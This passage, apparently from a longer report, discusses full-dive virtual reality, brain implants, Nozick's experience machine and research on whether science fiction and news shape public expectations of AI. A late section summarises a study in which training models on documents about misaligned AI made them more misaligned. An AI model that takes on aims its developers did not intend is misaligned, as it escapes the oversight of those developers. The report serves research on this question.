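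Uploading has the closest connection to virtual reality. If Moravec was right that a human mind needs a body, an upload would need either a simulated body or a robot. A virtual world would also be much easier to provide for an upload than for a living person, because the computer could send signals straight to the simulated brain, with no surgery and no real senses to block. Making the upload is the hard part. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't record everything that affects how neurons behave. Uploading might come before an intelligence explosion. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where people learn to copy brains before they can write an AI of human ability.

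### What full-dive virtual reality would require

A full-dive system would have to do several things at once:

- produce convincing signals for sight, hearing, touch, temperature, taste, smell, balance and the position of the limbs;
- suppress the real signals from the same senses;
- read the movements a person intends to make and stop the muscles from making them, without stopping the breathing;
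- keep doing all this for years without damaging the brain.

In The Kurzweil Library's *Interview with Robert Freitas (Part 2)* (2005), the nanotechnology researcher broke Kurzweil's scenario into similar parts and judged that it would be feasible one day. Blocking movement has a natural precedent, since the brain paralyses most muscles during dreams. Balance could be a reason to prefer full-dive to a headset, which makes some people sick because their eyes detect movement that their inner ears don't. A system that controlled both senses could make the signals agree.

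The number of connections is a much bigger problem. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If every fibre needed its own electrode, the eyes alone would take about 2,000 such implants, though far fewer may be enough. A cochlear implant uses at most about 22 electrodes in place of some 30,000 auditory nerve fibres, and most users learn to follow speech, although music often sounds poor. Perhaps the brain can fill in a virtual world from sparse hints, as Vinge imagined, but nobody knows how many connections a convincing one would need.

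Existing brain implants mostly read signals. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that US regulators have allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The company announced this on 25 November 2026. By then, more than 30 people had received its implant, which lets paralysed people control computers. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its Connexus implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, could speak through a computer in real time. She chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

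| Device | Electrodes or pixels | People | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's implant | 1,024 | More than 30 | Reads intended movements |
| Paradromics' Connexus | 421 | First participant in 2026 | Reads intended speech |
| Synchron's Stentrode | 16 | 10 by 2025 | Reads intended movements from inside a blood vessel |
| PRIMA retinal implant | 378 | 38 in its main trial | Sends a coarse image to the centre of the retina |
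| Cochlear implants | Up to about 22 | About 1 million devices by 2022 | Send sound to the auditory nerve |

The devices that send signals into the nervous system are older or cruder, and each serves one sense. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming trial of an implant to restore sight and mentions a test in a blind cat named Kaya. Paradromics' *Platform* reports an information rate of more than 200 bits per second, which the company calls 20 times faster than any rival. Vinge's 1993 estimate for a connection to the optic nerve was 5,000 times that rate.

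Press coverage can make a merger of humans and machines seem closer than it is. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. The introduction raises the question of whether he portends a future in which humans and machines become one. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking, which matters enormously to a paralysed man but is very far from a merger.

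Stentrode reaches the brain through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull, but from inside the vein its 16 electrodes can pick up only the combined activity of many cells. Doctors can also stimulate the brain from outside with magnets or ultrasound, but these methods affect many thousands of cells at once. Kurzweil's nanobots would reach individual fibres without surgery, but nobody has built one that can.

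### Which steps faster thinking would shorten

AI could speed up much of this work. It already translates brain signals into words, and better AI could design electrodes, predict which materials will irritate the brain and spot early signs of trouble. But some questions take time to answer however clever the researcher, such as whether implanted electrodes will keep working for years. Paradromics reported in October 2026 that its electrodes had recorded stable signals for more than four years in two sheep.

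Suppose, only for illustration, that a safe full-dive implant needs 20 years of development, with 12 for design and analysis and 8 for waiting to see how it affects animals and patients. If machines did the design and analysis a hundred times as fast, those 12 years would shrink to about six weeks, but the project would still take just over 8 years.

A superintelligence might get around the wait by testing many designs at once, or by simulating the brain so accurately that fewer trials were needed. But a simulation would need data to predict ten years of scarring, and there is little available. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that studies had few participants, some of whom appeared in more than one study, and that long-term monitoring was incomplete. Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

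Approval would also be harder to get for entertainment than for medicine. Someone who can no longer speak may reasonably accept brain surgery to get a voice back, while a healthy person who wants a better game has much less to gain from the same risk. Governments could relax the rules, or volunteers could ignore them, so the delay depends partly on how careful people choose to be.

All this makes Kurzweil's date of the 2030s very unlikely on the present trend, but not impossible after an intelligence explosion. If machines took over the design work in 2028, more than a decade would be left for the trials. The 8 years in the example would fit if the first design worked.

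### Headsets and generated worlds

In 1992 Moravec expected that within a few decades people would spend more time in remote and virtual realities than in their immediate surroundings. That may be true of screens, but it is far from true of headsets. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reports the research firm Omdia's estimate that companies shipped 1.9 million headsets and display glasses in the first half of 2026, down 38.7% from a year earlier.

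Market researchers disagree about total shipments but agree that headset shipments are falling. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports that overall shipments rose 5.1% in the second quarter, but only because of light glasses that work mainly as a display. Shipments of virtual reality headsets fell 37.6%, and those of mixed reality headsets, which also show the real room, fell 22.3%. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) puts the fall for virtual reality headsets at 18%. Both firms mention that Meta, the largest headset seller, raised its prices because memory chips had become more expensive.

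Meta is also slowing its investment in virtual reality. According to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), its headset and smart-glasses division lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company would spend more slowly on virtual reality to put "personal superintelligence" first. In the popular image, AI and virtual reality arrive together, but at Meta they compete for the same money. People who expect a superintelligence to build full-dive virtual reality could reply that AI should come first.

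Counterpoint Research expects more demand for headsets from the robotics industry this year, especially in China, where people wear them to control robots from a distance and to collect data that helps robots learn to use their bodies. These headsets are the nearest commercial equivalent of Moravec's harness, which was supposed to let people leave their own bodies behind.

AI has made faster progress on the content of virtual worlds. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which turns a written description into a place the user can walk around in, generating each frame in response to the user's movements. It ran at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. Newer systems have probably improved on both figures. This could remove an obstacle, because human artists could never build a separate world for every user, but it doesn't help connect virtual reality directly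 to the nervous system. DeepMind also intended Genie 3 for training AI agents, so AI systems may spend far more time in generated worlds than people do.

### Reward or trap

People who look forward to full-dive virtual reality replace Vinge's unforeseeable event with a life they can easily picture, in which they have the same personality and tastes but much better entertainment. This makes the idea more attractive and easier to explain, but it also treats a change in who controls the world as if it were a product for individual consumers.

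The story of virtual reality as a trap is just as familiar, because it needs only a jailer and a hero. Writers meant it as a warning, but Boucher and McAvan (2026) describe a widespread view that technology billionaires have turned the dystopias of 1980s and 1990s science fiction into utopias. The novelist Charles Stross, quoted in Willison (2023), says the billionaires "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

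*Prime Intellect* is more interesting than either version because its trap is a reward that works as intended. Williams had known blackjack card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He concluded that people enjoy gaining abilities more than having power, so a machine that solved every problem would leave them with "nothing to do". This is a good objection to a world that grants every wish at once, but a weaker one to a world with difficult games, unless it matters that the difficulty is artificial.

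The philosopher Robert Nozick thought it mattered whether our experiences were real. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You would choose two years of experiences at a time, and once inside you would think it was really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can make.

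Chalmers defends virtual life in *Reality+* (2022). He points out that Nozick's machine deceives its users and follows a script, whereas people in ordinary virtual worlds usually know where they are, make their own choices and deal with other real people. A promise made to a friend in a simulation is still a promise. He also argues that virtual objects are real. A virtual tree is a pattern of data in a computer that affects other things, so it exists, even though it isn't made of wood. In an earlier essay on *The Matrix*, he concluded that someone who had lived in such a simulation since birth would be right to believe that they had hands, and wrong only about what hands are ultimately made of.

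Other philosophers, including Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, reply that virtual things are more like props in a game of make-believe, so slaying a virtual dragon would be a kind of pretending. That seems right for dragons but much less so for conversations, so Chalmers's case is strongest for a world that people share. It is weaker for the private paradise that many full-dive enthusiasts describe, in which an AI plays all the other characters, unless those characters have minds.

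People's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine may also partly reflect a preference for the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real life outside it, 46% chose to stay connected. If contact with reality mattered most to people, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave.

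In *The Matrix*, Cypher makes that choice with full information. He betrays his friends in return for a rich and famous life in the simulation, and asks to remember nothing of the real world. Chalmers's defence doesn't cover him, because he is asking to be deceived, by machines that could change his world or switch it off at any time. Even if nobody deceived it, an uploaded mind would also depend entirely on whoever controlled the computer for its safety, because it would have no body to go back to.

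## Whether fiction and news change what people expect

Films and novels supplied most of the robots and virtual worlds in the popular image, but people can enjoy a story without believing it. The main theory of how stories might change belief is cultivation theory, developed by the communication researcher George Gerbner. It holds that seeing the same media portrayals for years shifts what people take to be real or likely, so a single film should make little difference. Gerbner began counting violent acts on American television in the late 1960s, and he found that heavy viewers thought the world more dangerous than light viewers did. Researchers have found consistent but small links between viewing and belief. Across five decades of studies, the average correlation is about 0.1, which means that viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's beliefs.

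Researchers apply the theory both to what people expect and to how they feel about it, but the two can be unrelated. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. People's ratings of how good a development would be depended almost entirely on the risks and benefits they saw in it, and had no clear relation to how likely they thought it was. Most studies of science fiction measure fear or support, so they are weaker evidence about whether people expect a Singularity.

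### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction and how closely they followed science and technology news. They also asked about mind uploading and terraforming (making other planets habitable), neither of which exists. The table shows the estimated gap between people at opposite ends of each media scale, after allowing for age, gender, education, income and several other differences. The science fiction scale ran from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

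| Gap between the bottom and top of the scale | Support for uploading (0–4) | Uploading seems likely (0–3) | Support for terraforming (0–4) | Terraforming seems likely (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction | 0.93 | No clear gap | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Following science news | 1.26 | 0.87 | 1.23 | 0.87 |

Frequent viewers of science fiction were keener on mind uploading but not clearly more inclined to expect it. People who followed the news closely were keener on both technologies and also thought them more likely. Total viewing of films and television had no clear correlation with any of these opinions, which counts against the original form of Gerbner's theory, in which television as a whole shapes belief. (The average American in the survey leaned slightly towards thinking that people would develop mind uploading.)

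The researchers suspected that getting absorbed in a story matters more than how often people watch. People who felt more immersed rated uploading as a little more likely, by about 0.27 points from one end of the immersion scale to the other. But anyone who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored zero for immersion, so it is hard to separate immersion from how often people watch.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply cultivation theory to AGI itself in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. They distinguish a cognitive pathway from an emotional one and argue that news and entertainment media differ, as they did in the 2024 survey.

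Such comparisons can't show whether viewing changes beliefs or people choose what to watch because of their beliefs. Someone who already hopes to upload her mind has a good reason to watch *Black Mirror*, a television series with several episodes about uploading. A third factor, such as a love of technology, could also lead people both to watch science fiction and to expect uploading. Suppose that 300 people in a group of 1,000 love technology, and that 60% of them watch science fiction and 60% expect uploading. Among everyone else, both figures are 30%. If watching has no effect on anyone, 44% of viewers will still expect uploading, compared with 36% of non-viewers, because a larger share of viewers love technology. The researchers could adjust for age and income, but they had no measure of how much people had liked technology before they started watching.

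Surveys have linked watching science fiction to both fear of AI and enthusiasm for it. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, described by Pintér, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. Yet in a 2020 survey reported by the University of Delaware, avid science fiction viewers were more favourable towards developing AI than non-viewers, 55% of whom were in favour. Both results could be right, since a person can fear a technology and still want it.

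Paul Brewer, who worked on the Delaware survey, also led a panel study, which questioned the same people more than once and so can show whose opinions changed. According to Pintér, watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often talked about technology supported it less. This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't show what caused the difference, because people who follow technology news and people who often talk about technology differ in many other ways.

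Media use is only one of several influences on opinions about AI. In *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, a survey of 981 US adults, trust was the best predictor of these opinions, followed by how people coped with feeling threatened by AI.

A simpler approach is to ask people whether films have influenced them. OpenAI's *R2 or T2?* reports a poll of 1,000 US adults. 54% said that the AI they saw on screen was already happening or would happen in time, while 14% called it fiction or said it would never happen. When asked how these portrayals made them feel about real AI, 29% said optimistic, 28% said pessimistic and 42% said they made no difference. The first result is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds, because some respondents may have been thinking of *WALL-E* and others of *The Terminator*. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them.

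Some people's idea of AI does match the popular image. Cave and colleagues' survey of the British public, which Brauner and colleagues summarise, found that a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. Films are a plausible source of that association, but so are toys, factories and the news.

### What people can imagine and what they think likely

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The students described the worst and the best future with AI and robots that they could imagine, however unlikely, and said separately what they expected to happen. Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review, so the two works are not independent.

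Students easily came up with bad futures, describing uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third sometimes just named a film, and one answered the question about a distant negative future with "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer, and most stayed close to the present, with better hospitals, smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap" and argue that science fiction gives people ready-made plots for disaster but very few for success.

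Most students, however, thought that the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two considered them highly realistic, and six entirely unrealistic. Those who thought something like the very bad scenarios could happen typically placed it 100 to 200 years away. That is far later than 2050, the median expert estimate for AGI, though AGI could arrive without any disaster.

Fiction seemed to influence even students who denied it. Eight said it had not affected their views, but seven of them brought it up without prompting, as did 50 of the 60 students overall. Some had never watched the films but knew the stories from jokes, friends and the internet. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. If this is common, surveys that count hours of viewing miss part of the exposure, because some people they classify as non-viewers know the plots.

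The interviews can't show that films caused the gap, because every student had grown up among the same stories and there was no group without them for comparison. Bad futures may be easier to describe in any culture, since a disaster is a definite event and a good life is mostly a lack of disasters. An experiment could test whether films are the cause by giving some people a detailed story about a good future and checking whether they then invented better ones.

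By the second round, students relied more on their own experience with ChatGPT and similar tools, and worried more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought real AI showed the films were exaggerated, while others thought it made them more believable. A few had reacted against the films' constant gloom and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot.

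Pintér describes an older British project in which people used fiction in a similarly playful way. Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. People often mentioned science fiction, but frequently as a joke or a quick way to make a point, and seldom as a source of facts.

### Labels, stories and headlines

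Experiments can separate the effect of what people watch from their reasons for choosing it, because the researcher decides at random who sees what. In Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe how they tested the common claim that killer-robot films turn the public against autonomous weapons. In 2013 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Half answered questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen before giving their opinion of the weapons, and half afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

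Neither the label nor the reminder had a clear effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that support for a ban was the same whether the question mentioned the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed if the film questions came first. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

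The result for devoted fans is the most interesting because the questions were in random order, so something about the reminder probably changed their answers. It is also the least certain, since it concerns a small part of the sample. The lack of an effect on everyone else is hard to interpret. A reminder would do nothing if the films had never influenced people, or if they had influenced everybody years earlier. Young and Carpenter prefer the first explanation, partly because few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition.

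Stories can also make robots more welcome. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) introduced 75 people to Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face, stubs for arms and no legs. Beforehand, some read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. The story readers found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. They also found it more appealing, according to OnFiction (2015), a research bulletin. Their reactions differed from those of the leaflet readers, which suggests that the story did something that information alone did not. But the experiment used one story and one very unusual robot, and it measured a first impression.

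Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, used a whole film and checked whether its effect lasted. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or a science-fiction comedy with no robots. Afterwards, the first group had a clearer idea of what care robots could do. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale, a large effect of slightly more than one standard deviation, and it was still 0.97 points two weeks later. Part of the effect may be memory, because one question asked whether people could name chores a robot might do for an old person, and the first group had just watched a robot do them.

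The students' willingness to use such a robot hardly differed between the groups. It was 0.16 points higher in the robot-film group straight afterwards and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. With so few students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film makes the idea clearer, a clearer idea feels closer to one's own life, and people who feel that closeness are more willing to use the robot. The experiment controlled only the first step. The other two are correlations and have the same weakness as the surveys.

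The largest experiments used news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in all. Some people read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential threat raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, but it was no longer clear after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

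These changes are small, and some of the effect may have been general alarm, since the same headlines in the first experiment also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without believing that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and asked about likelihood separately in the other two, but they report a consistent increase only in perceived capability. They asked these questions in the same survey that showed the headlines and report no follow-up, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

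The experiments mainly tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the Singularity often say. They found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not replicate this. Whatever they had read, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Newspapers also have limited front-page space, so stories about extinction could still displace coverage of present harms.

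| What people saw | Participants | Main result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "killer robots", or a reminder of films | 1,000 | No clear effect overall, but the reminder affected devoted fans | In the same survey |
| A short story about a robot | 75 | The robot seemed less eerie | At the first meeting |
| A full-length film about a care robot | 56 | A much clearer idea of such robots, but no clear change in willingness to use one | Immediately and two weeks later |
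| Five headlines about AI catastrophe | 10,800 | A small rise in AI's perceived capability to cause one | In the same survey |

In a 2021 experiment that Pintér reviews, James Bingaman and colleagues presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, using text and pictures that included images from films. Which version people saw affected how much they supported developing or banning AI. But a text of this kind openly tells readers what to think of AI, which most films don't do.

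In 2024 Ardra P. Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science-fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Nearly half considered a takeover by technology realistic. As Pintér points out, nobody recorded what the students had thought beforehand, so they may already have held that view.

None of these experiments appears to have used a story about AI designing better AI, or measured whether people expected an intelligence explosion. A simple test would be to show *Transcendence* to some participants and then ask all of them how fast they expect AI to improve.

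### Virtual worlds

The research gap is even larger for virtual reality, where no published study appears to have tested whether *The Matrix* or *Sword Art Online* makes people expect to live in simulated worlds. The mind-uploading survey comes closest, but there watching science fiction was more strongly associated with wanting the technology than with expecting it. *The Matrix* came up often in the Budapest interviews, but as an example of a bad future that few students believed in.

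*Black Mirror* would suit an experiment because two of its episodes portray mind uploading in opposite ways. In "San Junipero", two lovers live on together in a simulated town after they die. In "White Christmas", a man imprisons uploaded minds and makes them work as servants. Researchers could show each episode to a different group and an unrelated drama to a third, then ask all three how likely they think mind uploading is and when they expect it. Asking again after six months would show whether any effect lasted.

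There is more evidence about the people who build virtual reality. Appel and colleagues cite an account by Jeremy Bailenson and others, which describes how novels by William Gibson and Neal Stephenson gave researchers questions to work on and a standard to aim for. The media scholar David Kirby argues that the film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) helped in the same way, although it is a horror story in which virtual reality turns a gentle gardener into a killer. He thinks that seeing an invention work on screen can make people want it even when the plot is a warning. This might explain why viewers of science fiction were keener on mind uploading despite all the stories in which it goes wrong. But these are case histories, and engineers would probably have built headsets without the novels.

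### Stories as training data

AI models also learn from stories about AI, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

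This result is firmer than any from the human studies, because the team controlled what the models learned from. It means that depictions of AI could affect how an intelligence explosion went even if they never changed anyone's expectations. It doesn't show that *The Terminator* has made today's AI dangerous. The team generated the extra documents for the experiment, whereas ordinary training data mixes fiction with news, research and everything else, and the leading models go through much more training afterwards.

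### Where the designs agree and where they clash

The studies agree most clearly that fiction helps people imagine a technology more readily than it leads them to expect it. The Budapest students could describe a machine uprising in detail but did not expect one. The students who saw *Robot & Frank* understood care robots much better but were hardly more willing to use one. Frequent viewers of science fiction in the 2024 survey liked the idea of mind uploading without clearly expecting it. These studies used different methods in different countries, so a flaw in one questionnaire can't explain the pattern.

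News seems more closely linked to expectations than fiction is. In the survey, people who followed science news thought mind uploading and terraforming more likely, and in the experiment, headlines about catastrophe changed what people thought AI could do. This makes sense because news, unlike film, is presented as true. The two findings aren't fully comparable, though, because the survey covered years of ordinary reading about technologies people might welcome, while the experiment covered a few minutes of reading about disaster.

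Studies disagree most clearly about whether science fiction makes people fear AI or favour it. Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating science fiction as one thing. Cultivation theory works best when nearly everything on screen carries the same message, but AI is the villain in only about half of the films that feature it. Mara and Appel found that a friendly story made people more welcoming to a robot, while viewers of *The Terminator* were more opposed to autonomous weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*. A survey that adds up all the hours people spend watching science fiction could therefore find fear, enthusiasm or no effect, depending on what its respondents watched.

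The studies also differ widely in how often people used fiction to think about AI. Five-sixths of the Budapest students mentioned it, but only 11% of Brewer's panel did so when describing AI, and few of Young and Carpenter's respondents gave it as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons. The tasks were very different. People who have to imagine futures for half an hour will draw on films, while people who have to justify an opinion about a weapon can talk about accidents, responsibility and the laws of war. Fiction may therefore matter most for questions people know little about from other sources, as was the case with the Singularity until recently.

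The disagreement about lasting effects is harder to resolve. Cultivation theory concerns decades of exposure, but the longest follow-up in these experiments was two weeks, so they can't refute it. The surveys can't confirm it either. Nobody can randomly assign children to grow up without robot films, but researchers could question the same people before and after a major film about AI. Anthony Leiserowitz did something similar for climate change in 2004, when he surveyed Americans after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. People who had seen the film were more worried than those who had not, but they were too few to shift public opinion as a whole. A study of AI would be harder, because most participants would also have used a real AI system between the two interviews, and that system may well have changed in the meantime.
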